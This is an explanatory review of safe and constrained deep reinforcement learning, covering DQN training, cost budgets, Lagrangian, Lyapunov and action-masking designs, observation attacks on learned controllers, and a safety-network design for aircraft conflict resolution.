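# Safe deep Q-networks and constrained reinforcement learning against adversarial disturbances

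## How a learned controller chooses actions and how disturbances mislead it

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller receives a numerical reward after each action, and the training algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward over time. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network trained this way. It scores each of a finite set of actions, and the controller takes the action with the highest score. DeepMind built the first DQNs in 2013 to play Atari video games. Researchers have since tried DQNs and related designs on tasks where a bad action can hurt someone, such as following another car or keeping aircraft apart.

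A learned controller can fail because it learned to accept too much danger in exchange for reward. Constrained reinforcement learning addresses this by adding an explicit limit on danger to the training problem. But a controller that stays within its limit under normal conditions may still exceed it when a sensor gives a false reading, or when wind, a worn brake or an attacker pushes the system off course. Fixing one of these failures does not fix the other. Most of the evidence on both comes from simulation, and much of it involves controllers other than DQNs.

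### States, actions and Q-values

The usual model of the problem is the Markov decision process. At each time step the system is in some state. For a car, the state includes the gap to the vehicle ahead and the speeds of both vehicles. The controller receives an observation, which may be the state itself or a partial or noisy reading of it, and picks an action. The system then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the controller receives a reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions.

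Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so at γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, Q-values obey the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

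where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. In words, an action is worth the reward it brings now plus the discounted worth of the best action after it.

A table with one entry per state and action is hopeless when the state is a screen full of pixels. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put a neural network in its place. Training runs in a loop:

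1. The network takes in the current state and outputs one Q-value per action in a single pass. For Atari the input was the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and the games had between 4 and 18 actions.
2. The controller takes the action with the highest Q-value most of the time and a random one otherwise, so that it keeps exploring. The Atari agents began with purely random moves and came down to 10% over the first million frames.
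3. The state, action, reward and next state go into a replay buffer, which in this case held the latest million frames.
4. The algorithm draws a random batch of 32 old transitions from the buffer. Consecutive frames look much alike, and training on them in order can send the network into a feedback loop.
5. For each transition it computes the Bellman target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), or just r if the episode ended there.
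6. It adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between that target and the network's current Q(s, a).

The Q-values inside the target come from an older copy of the weights, the target network, which the algorithm refreshes only now and then. Otherwise every update would shift the target along with the estimate. (The 2013 paper already wrote its loss with the previous weights held fixed. The periodic refresh came with DeepMind's 2015 version.)

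After training, the controller stops making random moves and always takes the action with the highest score. Suppose a car can either brake, which scores 5 at any gap, or keep its speed, which scores 0.25 times the gap in metres. At a true gap of 18 m, keeping speed scores 4.5, so the car brakes. The two scores are equal at 20 m. Just below that gap the car brakes, and just above it the car keeps its speed, although the scores barely change.

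### Why a collision penalty does not fix a level of safety

The obvious way to make such a car careful is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever it crashes. Designers set the size of that penalty by hand, according to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of rewards for autonomous driving, and a near miss scores the same as a comfortable drive under a plain collision penalty. Some designs scale the penalty with the speed at impact or the time left before a collision, but designers still have to choose the scale.

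The penalty designers choose for a crash determines how much crash risk the controller will accept to complete a trip. Suppose a completed trip earns 100, a trip that ends in a crash earns −900, and staying parked earns nothing. Driving then has a higher expected reward than parking whenever the chance of a crash is below 10%, so these rewards make any risk below 10% acceptable, even though nobody specified that threshold.

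Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked out these implied rates for published driving rewards. Nine of the reward functions they studied closely allowed the calculation. Seven of the nine gave a higher total to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that never leaves its parking space. Even the strictest would approve a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.)

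There is some reason to keep penalties low, because a heavy one early in training can teach a controller that still drives poorly to do nothing. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true weight as the driving improves. This seems sensible, but it requires knowing the true weight.

Searching for suitable penalty weights quickly takes a lot of computation. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) gave a simulated agent a navigation task with up to three side requirements: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off forbidden terrain 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, in every combination. With two requirements, 2 of the 49 trained agents met both and still did the task well. With three, none of the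 343 agents met all the requirements and did the task well. These agents were trained for continuous control and were not DQNs, but the search problem does not depend on the learning algorithm.

There may also be no penalty weight that gives the right answer. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which is about deep learning in general, gives a simple example. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some level d between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin x equals d. Replacing the constraint with a weighted penalty means minimising cos x + c · sin x instead. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and the constraint is violated. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is lower than it needs to be and cos x is at its largest. No value of c makes the point where sin x equals d the minimum.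 Finding out in advance whether a real problem behaves this way would require solving the constrained version first.

They also point out that lowering a penalty coefficient can pass for routine tuning, whereas loosening a stated limit is plainly visible. For safety work, this may matter more than their more mathematical point.

When Mnih and colleagues trained DQNs, they clipped every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 so that one learning rate would work across games. They acknowledged that the agent then cannot tell large rewards from small ones. With this clipping, for example, a collision penalty of 1,000 has the same effect on training as a penalty of 1.

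### Costs and budgets

The alternative is to take danger out of the reward and count it separately. A cost is a second signal, positive when the system violates a safety requirement. A cost budget d is the highest expected total cost that a policy may incur. Together with the ordinary ingredients they make a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) sets out compactly:

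maximise J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

Here J_r(π) is the expected discounted reward of policy π, and J_c(π) is its expected total cost over an episode. A policy whose expected cost exceeds the budget is inadmissible, regardless of its reward. Algorithms usually meet the budget by adjusting the weight on cost (a Lagrange multiplier) during training instead of fixing it beforehand.

Some papers discount costs as they do rewards, including *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a safety benchmark built on the video game Doom. With discounting, a crash late in the episode uses up less of the budget than the same crash at the start. The budget also limits only the average cost across episodes, so with d = 10, a policy may incur no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 100 in the tenth.

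A budget is easiest to interpret when the cost is 1 in every time step where the bad event happens and 0 otherwise. The average cost per step is then the share of steps in which the event happens, and Roy and colleagues use this to let a designer ask for "at most 1% of steps" directly. They also recall an older theoretical result that the best policy in a CMDP sometimes has to randomise between actions. This is awkward for a plain DQN, which never randomises.

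Ramirez and colleagues argue for constraints but concede that a controller can satisfy a constraint in training and still violate it on new data. An attacker can deliberately supply such data.

### False observations, changed actions, disturbed dynamics

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on learned controllers by their target, which can be the environment, observations, rewards, actions or policy. A DQN no longer uses rewards once it is trained, so tampering with them matters only during training. Observations, actions and the environment remain exposed while the controller runs.

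If the invented car is again at a true gap of 18 m, but its distance sensor has an error of +3 m, the sensor reads 21 m. The controller then values keeping speed at 5.25 and braking at 5, so the car does not brake. The 21 m reading is a false observation. The road has not changed, and keeping speed is still worth only 4.5 at the true gap.

Suppose instead that the sensor correctly reads 18 m and the controller orders the brake. In a changed action, a fault or an intruder between the controller and the wheels weakens the order or replaces it with another. In disturbed dynamics, the brakes obey, but the car slides because the road is more slippery than any road in training. Both alter how the car moves, and the term dynamics disturbance covers both. An observation attack leaves the true state unchanged and affects the car only through the action the controller chooses.

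The distinction matters because a defence against one threat can be useless against another. A perfect sensor does not prevent skidding on ice, and a controller built to withstand gusts of wind can still accept a false reading of 21 m and drive on. Test suites also differ in what they disturb. According to Tomilin and colleagues, Safe-Control-Gym disturbs the dynamics, while RWRL perturbs actions, observations and physical quantities on simulated robots.

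### When the controller acts on a false state

An adversary that could report anything could easily defeat any controller, so researchers limit how much it can change an observation. The perturbation bound, written epsilon (ε), is the largest change allowed, measured in a stated norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, every number in the input may shift by up to ε. Under the ℓ1 norm, the absolute changes may sum to at most ε, and the adversary can concentrate them on a few numbers. Because ε also depends on the units of the input, an ε of 0.05 in rescaled joint angles can't be compared directly with an ε of 3 m on a distance sensor.

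With ε = 3 m, a sensor error can change the car's action only when the true distance is within 3 m of the 20 m crossing point. Below 17 m, the car brakes despite any error within the bound. Between 17 and 20 m, an error can stop the car from braking when it needs to, and between 20 and 23 m, an error can make it brake unnecessarily.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalized this as the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds to the ordinary process a set B(s) of false states that the adversary may report when the true state is s, usually everything within ε of s. At each step, the adversary picks a false state ν(s) from B(s), the controller chooses an action based on ν(s), and the system moves on from the true state s under that action. In the car example, the real gap closes from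 18 m while the controller acts on a reading of 21 m, and at the next step the adversary may add a fresh error to the new gap.

This is harsher than ordinary sensor noise. A noise model gives each error a probability, and an error of −3 m at 18 m would do no harm, since the car would brake anyway. The adversary always picks the +3. For a fixed DQN, the value of a state under the worst such adversary satisfies

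V(s) = minimum over ŝ in B(s) of the expected value of [ r + γ · V(s′) ],

where the action is the one the DQN takes on reading ŝ, while r and s′ follow from the true s.

Some facts about ordinary decision processes no longer hold when an adversary can misreport the state. Zhang and colleagues prove that a random policy can then beat every deterministic one, and that there may be no policy that is best in every state. In their three-state example, the adversary reduces the normally optimal policy's reward to zero but does not lower the reward of a policy that picks actions at random. Their theory assumes that the adversary's error depends only on the current state, so it does not cover an adversary who adapts during the episode.

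The value a policy loses to false states is at most a constant times the largest change that any allowed false state can cause in its action probabilities. For a DQN, that change is 0 if the top action stays the same and 1 if it doesn't. With γ = 0.99, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest single reward, far more than any policy could lose, so the bound is informative only if no allowed error changes the top action in any state. SA-DQN, a hardened variant of DQN, is trained to keep the top action the same under these errors.

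When the input is a single sensor reading, an attacker can find the worst error by trying both ends of the range. For an Atari input, which has 28,224 numbers, attackers use gradients instead. The fast gradient sign method computes whether raising or lowering each number would weaken the network's preference for its current action. It then shifts every number by the full ε in that direction.

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, ran this attack on four Atari games against DQN and two policy-gradient algorithms, TRPO and A3C, which adjust action probabilities directly. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.001 often cut the score by half or more, and DQN was the most susceptible. A change that small is rounded away when the image is converted back to 8-bit format, so the attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the software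 rather than the scene before the camera. The attacker would not necessarily need the victim's network, because perturbations computed on a separately trained network often worked too, though less well.

Zhang and colleagues let an attack change each pixel by at most one brightness level of an 8-bit image (ε = 1/255), using ten gradient steps. An ordinary DQN's score fell from 21 to −21 in Pong, the best and worst possible scores, and from 34 to 0 in Freeway.

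### What counts as unsafe behaviour

Those Pong scores show how easily a small error changes a DQN's action, but they measure lost reward, and a controller can lose a great deal of reward without being dangerous. Studies of safety need to count unsafe events directly. For cars, they often report the collision rate, which is the share of test runs that end in a crash, or the distance driven per collision. For aircraft, they count losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the required minimum distance. Studies built on a CMDP usually report the total cost per episode.

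Total cost is the hardest of these to interpret because each benchmark defines its own. The *CRAX* benchmark (2026) assigns a fixed cost to any step in which the agent exceeds a speed limit or leaves the permitted region, but its cost for rising above a height threshold increases with the agent's height. In *HASARD*, a longer fall incurs a higher cost than a short one. A total cost of 20 in *CRAX* therefore can't be compared with a total cost of 20 in *HASARD*.

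The measured cost also depends on when it is counted. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that on simulated tasks with speed limits, its algorithm, COX-Q, kept the cost below the budget while gathering training data and close to zero in testing. A total also doesn't show clustering, since ten unsafe steps scattered over an episode add up to the same cost as ten in a row. For this reason, *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) proposes tracking the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps during training.

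All of these figures are natural unless someone interferes with the controller during the count. Figures measured under attack are not enough on their own either, because a car that never moves has no collisions under any attack. A reader needs reward and cost, each with and without the attack. The size of the drop can't replace these figures, because a controller that already performs badly may drop very little. Zhang and colleagues tested a simulated two-legged walker under PPO, another policy-gradient algorithm. The ordinary version scored about 4,620 naturally and 914 under the strongest attack. A version that had spent half its training steps under attack never learned to walk, so its score barely changed, from −11 to −11.6.

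The score under attack also depends on the attack used. At the same ε, the same ordinary walker still scored about 4,480 under random noise and 4,590 under an older gradient attack, so these two tests alone would have made it look robust.

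## Building safety constraints into deep Q-learning

An ordinary DQN does not account for a cost budget because its Q-values estimate only reward. Researchers have added the constraint to four parts of the method: the reward, the selection of actions from Q-values, the maximum in the Bellman target, and the safety limit itself. These designs differ considerably in what they guarantee, but all assume that the controller observes the true state.

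### Lagrangian Q-learning: a price on cost

Lagrangian Q-learning subtracts λ times the cost c from each reward, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The Bellman target becomes

r − λc + γ · max Q(s′, a′).

At intervals, often after each episode, the algorithm compares the measured cost J_c with the budget d and changes the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + β · (J_c − d)),

where β is a small step size. The multiplier rises while cost exceeds the budget and falls once cost drops below it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint. If the replay buffer stores r and c separately, the algorithm can reprice old transitions whenever λ changes.

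Suppose a car may spend 5 steps per trip too close to the vehicle ahead. Fast driving earns 100 and spends 10 steps too close, while slow driving earns 60 and spends none. With a penalty of λ for each step too close, fast driving scores higher while λ is below 4. If λ starts at 0 and its step size β is 0.1, each fast trip raises λ by 0.5, so the car makes eight trips at twice its budget before λ reaches 4. After that, the car keeps switching between the two styles, because each slow trip lowers λ by 0.5 and lets fast driving score higher again.

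According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), the method converges to the best policy within the budget in the limit of infinite data, because CMDPs have no duality gap. At the right λ, then, the best penalised score equals the best reward obtainable within the budget. For the car, the right λ is 4. Fast driving then scores 100 minus 4 for each of its 5 steps over budget, slow driving scores 60 plus 4 for each of its 5 unused steps, and both come to 80. A car that drives fast on a random half of its trips and slowly on the rest also earns 80 on average, at an average cost of exactly 5. (The problem with cos x and sin x has a gap because x must be a single value, not a mixture.) But a plain DQN can't mix fast and slow driving in this way, so its cost is 10 when λ is slightly below 4 and 0 when λ is slightly above.

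The Lagrangian method also has practical problems. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* that it has no general guarantee on how fast it converges, that a good starting value for λ is hard to guess, and that the policy may exceed the constraint budget at any time before convergence. The last problem matters most when training happens on real hardware.

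Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the swings in λ to the usual update, which behaves like integral control, a scheme that corrects a system according to its accumulated past error. The multiplier keeps climbing until cost is below the budget, and then takes time to come down. They damped the swings by adding a term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is changing. They tested policy-gradient agents on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with no adversary, so the improvement they report is for normal operation.

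Estimating cost with a neural network, as a DQN would, raises two further problems. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that an off-policy Lagrangian agent (one that learns from stored transitions) was sensitive to the step size of the multiplier λ on a simulated speed-limit task. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022), biased cost estimates prevented an actor-critic agent, which trains one network to act and others to score its actions, from learning a safe policy. The paper switched from setting λ with the network's estimates to using the actual cost of each training episode.

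A single λ also applies to all states at once, so it can keep the average risk within budget while one kind of junction stays dangerous. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this its main objection to a single λ. The natural remedy is a network that outputs a separate λ for each state, but the same paper warns that such a network amplifies the oscillations. In the 2022 speed-limit study, Feasible Actor-Critic, which uses a multiplier network, also oscillated more than the other agents.

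### Lyapunov safe DQN: an allowance at every state

Chow and colleagues wanted a policy that stays within budget during training as well as at the end. In control theory, a Lyapunov function is a quantity, like stored energy, that can only run down as the system moves. They use one as a safety allowance. The function L gives each state a non-negative number, the starting state s₀ gets at most the whole budget d, and at every state

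L(s) ≥ c(s) + expected value of L(s′).

If a policy satisfies this inequality everywhere, each step reduces the allowance by at least that step's expected cost. The allowance never goes below zero, so the total expected cost can't exceed L(s₀), which is at most d. The inequality therefore replaces a single limit on the whole episode with a separate limit on the action probabilities at each state.

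To construct L, the algorithm needs a baseline policy that already meets the budget. It takes the baseline's expected cost and spreads the unused part of the budget evenly over the expected length of an episode:

u = (d − expected cost of the baseline) / (expected number of steps).

With a budget of 5, a baseline that costs 2 and episodes of 60 steps, u is 0.05 per step. Training then repeats these steps:

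1. The current policy acts, and the replay buffer stores the reward and the cost of each transition.
2. Three networks learn from sampled transitions. One estimates future reward (Q), one future cost (Q_D), and one the number of steps left in the episode (Q_T). The sum Q_L = Q_D + u · Q_T is the allowance that an action requires.
3. At each sampled state, the algorithm looks for the action probabilities π with the highest expected Q-value, subject to the condition that the sum over actions of (π(a) − π_B(a)) · Q_L(s, a) is at most u. Here π_B is the baseline. This is a small linear programme.
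4. The reward network's Bellman target uses these probabilities at the next state in place of the plain maximum.
5. A separate policy network learns to reproduce the probabilities, and from time to time it replaces the baseline.

Suppose the baseline policy always takes a detour with Q_L = 2.0, and a shortcut has Q_L = 2.2. With u = 0.05, this design lets the new policy randomise between the two, taking the shortcut with a probability of at most 0.05 / 0.2, or 25%.

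For small problems with exact calculations, Chow and colleagues prove that if the first policy meets the budget, every later one does too. Their proof that the result is also optimal requires the baseline to be close enough to the best policy, which is difficult to check without knowing that policy. When neural networks estimate Q_D and Q_T, the inequality is only as reliable as those estimates.

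The safe DQN was tested on a 25-by-25 grid with obstacles on about 30% of the squares. The agent earned 1,000 for reaching its destination and lost 1 per move. Each time it stood on an obstacle counted toward a limit of 1 or 5 visits. In some settings the safe DQN earned about as much as an unconstrained DQN, and once it had found a policy within the limit, its later policies also stayed within it. A Lagrangian version often earned less and exceeded the limit more easily during training, even though its multiplier was chosen through an extensive search.

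A cruder way to turn the budget into a per-step limit is to divide it by the maximum episode length. Here that would be 5 / 200, which caps the chance of landing on an obstacle at 2.5% per step. An agent under that rule could not deliberately cross a single obstacle, although its budget allows five. In the planning version of the test, where the algorithms had the true transition probabilities, such cautious methods stayed within budget but hardly improved on the baseline. The Lyapunov version of policy iteration stayed within budget at every obstacle density and performed well.

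In a later, less favourable test, Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021), in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, ran the safe DQN on similar grids and found that it reached a safe policy only towards the end of training. This is compatible with the account of Chow and colleagues, who started their learning agents from a randomised baseline to make the task harder, so the guarantee, which requires a safe start, did not yet apply. Jeddi and colleagues note that many real tasks have no known safe policy to start from. Their version adds a memory of past observations and a set of networks that estimate the chance of a violation, and it stayed within budget from the first episodes. In the same tests, TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier never stayed within budget, while PPO with one did so at almost all obstacle densities but collected much less reward than either DQN-based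 method.

In both studies, the agent moved to a random neighbouring square 5% of the time. This simulates sensing and control noise, but neither study tested an adversary that deliberately chooses its disturbances.

### Deep Constrained Q-learning: a maximum over safe actions only

For some tasks designers can say outright which actions are unacceptable in a given state. An action mask then removes those actions before the controller picks the highest Q-value. The simplest procedure is to train an ordinary DQN and apply the mask afterwards. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, show that this can give a needlessly poor policy, and they apply the mask inside the Bellman target as well:

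r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs only over the actions that are safe in s′.

Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state with two further actions, a safe one worth 2 and an unsafe one worth 10, while an alternative to the first action is worth 5. With γ = 0.9, the ordinary target for the first action is 1 + 0.9 · 10 = 10, and the constrained target is 1 + 0.9 · 2 = 2.8. A DQN that applies the mask only at execution chooses the first action because its Q-value of 10 includes a reward the mask will stop it from collecting. In the next state the mask blocks the unsafe action, so the DQN ends up with a return of 2.8. The constrained DQN compares 2.8 with 5 and takes the alternative.

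*RECREG* (2026) proves that, with bounded rewards and γ below 1, each restricted update multiplies the error in the Q-values by at most γ, and that the values converge to the best ones obtainable under the restriction. The proof covers exact updates with a fixed set of safe actions. Under these conditions, the controller will obtain as much reward as the mask permits, but its safety depends entirely on the mask.

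An action mask that looks only one step ahead can approve an action that makes a later violation unavoidable. For example, a car approaching stopped traffic at high speed may not collide in the next step but may already be unable to brake in time. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) formally distinguishes the safe set, which contains the states that meet the constraints now, from the feasible set, which contains only the states from which the policy will keep meeting them.

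Kalweit and colleagues constrain what will happen over the next H steps under the current policy. The network learns the expected count of a constrained event for one step ahead, uses that to learn the count for two steps, and so on up to H. Because the horizon is fixed, the count needs no discounting, and a designer can directly set a limit, such as at most two lane changes in ten seconds.

Lane changing was also their test. In the traffic simulator SUMO, the constrained DQN chose between keeping its lane, moving left and moving right, and earned more reward the closer it drove to its desired speed. A separate low-level controller handled acceleration and the distance to the vehicle ahead. The mask combined three rules:

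- A planner had to predict that the lane change would leave enough room, assuming that the surrounding vehicles held their speed. Keeping the lane always counted as safe, so the controller never ran out of actions.
- The car had to move right when the gaps ahead were long enough, as German traffic rules require.
- The car could make at most two lane changes in ten seconds.

Kalweit and colleagues trained all methods on the same 500,000 transitions from a random policy, then tested them in driving scenarios with 20 to 80 vehicles. Over ten training runs, the constrained DQN was the only one that met every constraint at every step, and it also drove fast. A DQN with the mask applied only at execution never changed lanes in any run. They also tried adding a penalty to the reward or to the training loss, with 50 random settings for each. With these penalties, the cars drove either fast with many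 violations or slowly with few.

The constrained DQN and the two penalty methods all had the safety rule switched on at execution, so none of them had safety violations. The constrained DQN reduced violations of the keep-right and comfort rules by orders of magnitude. This is good evidence that masking during training produces better driving within a given mask, but not that it prevents more crashes than masking at execution does.

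The second test used HighD, which contains 147 hours of aerial recordings of German motorways. Kalweit and colleagues extracted about 20,000 transitions with some 5,000 lane changes, trained the constrained DQN on them, and evaluated it in SUMO. With 20 to 40 vehicles on the road, it drove as well as the version trained in simulation, but the two differed more with 50 or more vehicles. No real car was involved, and neither test included tampering with the car's observations or movement.

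The update works with a mask from any source, including the model-based shields that other designs place around a controller. However, it doesn't keep unsafe actions out of the training data. Kalweit and colleagues collected their transitions with a random policy in a simulator, where accidents did no harm. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) is stricter and learns only from trajectories that stay inside the safe set. These trajectories have to come from a handwritten policy or an existing dataset, and the paper acknowledges that in some environments it is hard to ensure that they never leave the safe set.

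### Wasserstein constrained Q-learning: a margin for estimation error

When no planner can identify the safe actions, a network has to learn which ones are safe, and it will sometimes be wrong. *Safe Wasserstein Constrained Deep Q-Learning* (2020) tightens the safety limit to allow for these errors. For each constraint, a second network D estimates how much violation an action leads to, and the controller may take only actions for which D is zero. Among these, it picks the one with the highest Q-value when exploiting what it has learned, and any of them when exploring.

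The network D is trained on a tightened constraint. If the true requirement is g ≤ 0, training uses g + q ≤ 0, where q is a positive offset. For example, with a voltage limit of 4.2 V and an offset of 0.1 V, the controller would treat 4.1 V as the limit.

The algorithm sets the size of the offset using the temporal-difference errors it collects for D during training. Each error is the gap between a Bellman target and the network's current estimate. The algorithm considers every distribution of errors within a certain Wasserstein distance of the collected ones, and makes the offset large enough for the worst distribution in that set. (The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other.) As the estimates improve, the offset shrinks and the controller can work closer to the true limit.

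In theory, this keeps the constraint satisfied with a chosen probability. The guarantee requires past errors to be a fair sample of future ones, but each update changes both the network and the states the controller visits. A small temporal-difference error also means only that the network's output is close to its own target, which may be wrong. In the first episode, the algorithm has no past errors to use, so the controller has no protection. On the paper's battery-charging task, the method was still generally safer than conventional ones.

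The study did not test the design against an adversary. Of the four designs, this one comes closest to protecting against a false reading, because a margin is the appropriate defense against a small sensor error. But its margin depends on how well the network has learned, so the offset shrinks during training even though an attacker's ε does not.

### Safe-Deep Q-Learning on drone networks

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used a much more elaborate version of the Lagrangian design to train five drones that serve as flying radio stations. Each drone has its own Q-network, which chooses the drone's movement, radio channels and transmission power. The drones earn reward for data sent to the ground. They must also deliver warning messages to one another reliably, save energy and stay at least 30 m apart.

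The algorithm, Safe-Deep Q-Learning, is a primal-dual method, which means that it alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multipliers. It treats two kinds of constraint differently. For a budget over the whole episode, it subtracts λ · (c − (1 − γ)d) from the reward at each step. The factor 1 − γ turns the total into a per-step allowance, so with γ = 0.95 a discounted budget of 10 allows 0.5 per step. For a limit that must hold at every moment, it subtracts

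ν · g⁺ + (ρ/2) · (g⁺)²,

where g⁺ is the amount by which the drone exceeds the limit, ν is another multiplier, and ρ is a coefficient that grows by 10% at each adjustment. The squared term makes large violations very expensive. Q-networks learn quickly, at every training step, and the multipliers change slowly, once per episode, to keep the two from chasing each other.

Peng and colleagues prove that violations of the momentary limits vanish as ρ goes to infinity. In the experiments, ρ stops at 100,000. The proof assumes that a policy that satisfies such a limit in total also satisfies it in expectation at each step. They acknowledge that this assumption looks strong, but describe ways to make it hold.

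They compared the method with an unconstrained multi-agent DQN and with MAPPO-Lagrangian, a multi-agent policy-gradient algorithm with a learned multiplier. The results over 100 test episodes were as follows.

| | Unconstrained DQN | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Safe-Deep Q-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of minimum distance | 19.99% | 10% | 0% |
| Warning messages delivered | 54% | 90% | 100% |
| Data rate to the ground (Mbps) | 65 | 65.37 | 50 |

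The zero in the first row is partly due to a separate deterministic layer that enforces two hard limits, a minimum distance between drones and an emergency battery threshold. The layer checks each action before the drone carries it out. If the action would break either limit, the layer makes the drone hover and cuts its transmission. Peng and colleagues credit this shield with the absence of collisions during training. Without it, the drones eventually learned to keep their distance but crashed along the way. The two baselines seem to have flown without the shield, so the gap between 0% and 19.99% compares the full method, including the shield, with an unprotected DQN. The shield also improved learning by blocking the worst exploratory actions. In training, the data rate settled at about 55 Mbps with the shield and about 48 Mbps without it.

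There is some evidence that the networks learned to keep the drones apart. Peng and colleagues tested them, without retraining, in groups of six to ten drones and measured the rate of violations in the networks' chosen actions before the shield intervened. The rate was zero for up to nine drones but 0.001 for ten, so the learned constraint did not hold at every group size. Message delivery fell from 84% with six drones to 52% with ten, which they attribute to interference because the drones shared only five channels.

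A second application used a reflecting panel to send emergency signals around collapsed buildings. An ordinary DQN met the signal-quality requirements in 81% of tests and used 6.75 watts. Safe-Deep Q-Learning met them in every test but used 9.96 watts.

The study includes no adversary in either application. The drones' shield calculates distances using the positions that other drones broadcast, and the Q-networks take the same distances as input. A single falsified position could therefore give both of them incorrect distances.

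### Why a cost budget does not cover false observations

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) limits the expected cumulative cost J_c(π) of a policy π that reads the true state s. When an attacker replaces s with a false state ν(s), the system in effect follows a different policy, π∘ν, whose cost training did not limit.

For example, a vehicle may face a crossing that is blocked half of the time, where driving on while it is blocked has a cost of 1. One policy drives when the crossing is clear and stops when it is blocked, while a second policy always stops. With correct observations, both have a cost of zero and so satisfy any budget. If an attacker reports "clear" at every step, the first policy has an expected cost of 50 over 100 steps, the highest possible, while the second still has a cost of zero. The cost under correct observations therefore cannot be used to predict which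 policy the attack would defeat. Constrained training would also pick the first policy, because always stopping earns no reward.

Local constraints are also vulnerable to false state readings. In the Lyapunov design, the inequality at state s limits the action probabilities for s, but under attack the controller uses the probabilities computed for another state, with that state's allowance. Deep Constrained Q-learning also bases its action mask on the reading. If the rule is to brake below 20 m, the earlier false reading of 21 m leaves "keep speed" on the list of allowed actions. A Lagrange multiplier λ responds only to costs that occurred in training. By the time an attacker appears, λ is fixed and influences the controller only through its effect on the Q-values.

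Changes to the dynamics undermine the budget in a similar way. J_c is an average over how the system moved in training, and a worn brake or a strong wind changes that average without altering any observation.

A constrained DQN does not necessarily fail under attack, since a policy that happens to keep generous distances may tolerate a 3 m error. But researchers have to measure the policy's cost under attack, or train it under attack so that the multiplier can respond to the attack's effect on cost. SafeDQN, a design for keeping aircraft apart that uses a separate network for safety, failed when researchers attacked it.

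## A separate safety network for aircraft conflict resolution, and its failure under attack

SafeDQN steers one aircraft through traffic that does not make way for it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, designed it for free flight, a proposed system in which aircraft choose their own paths instead of following instructions from the ground. It has a safety network that can block the aircraft's actions, which considerably reduced collisions in normal operation. However, the best version was also the most easily misled by false observations.

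The simulation is two-dimensional and deliberately simple. Between 3 and 25 other aircraft each follow a fixed route at a constant speed. The controlled aircraft starts in one of the four corners and has 1,000 steps to reach a random target. At each step it takes one of nine actions, which combine speeding up, slowing down or holding speed with turning left, turning right or flying straight. The reward is 1 for reaching the target, −1 for a collision, −0.5 for a conflict (a loss of separation) and −0.0001 for any other step.

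These penalties are far too light for aviation. Ignoring conflicts and discounting, a direct flight with a 50% chance of collision scores better than circling for all 1,000 steps, so any real caution has to come from the veto.

### Two networks and a veto

Wang and colleagues train one network on the goal rewards (the target and the step penalty) and another on the safety rewards (collisions and conflicts). The safety reward is in effect a cost with a minus sign, although no budget limits its total. The ordinary Q-value is then the sum of two parts:

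Q(s, a) = Q_goal(s, a) + Q_safe(s, a).

This holds because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, provided that both networks estimate the consequences of the same policy. The controller chooses an action as follows:

1. Both networks receive the same observation, and each outputs nine values, one per action.
2. The controller adds the two values for each action and picks the action with the highest sum.
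3. If that action's Q_safe is below a threshold δ, the controller discards it and picks the highest sum among the remaining actions.
4. It repeats this until it finds an action that meets the threshold.

Without the threshold, the controller would maximise the sum, as an ordinary DQN does. The study does not test the two networks without the veto, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from the veto and how much from splitting one learning problem into two easier ones.

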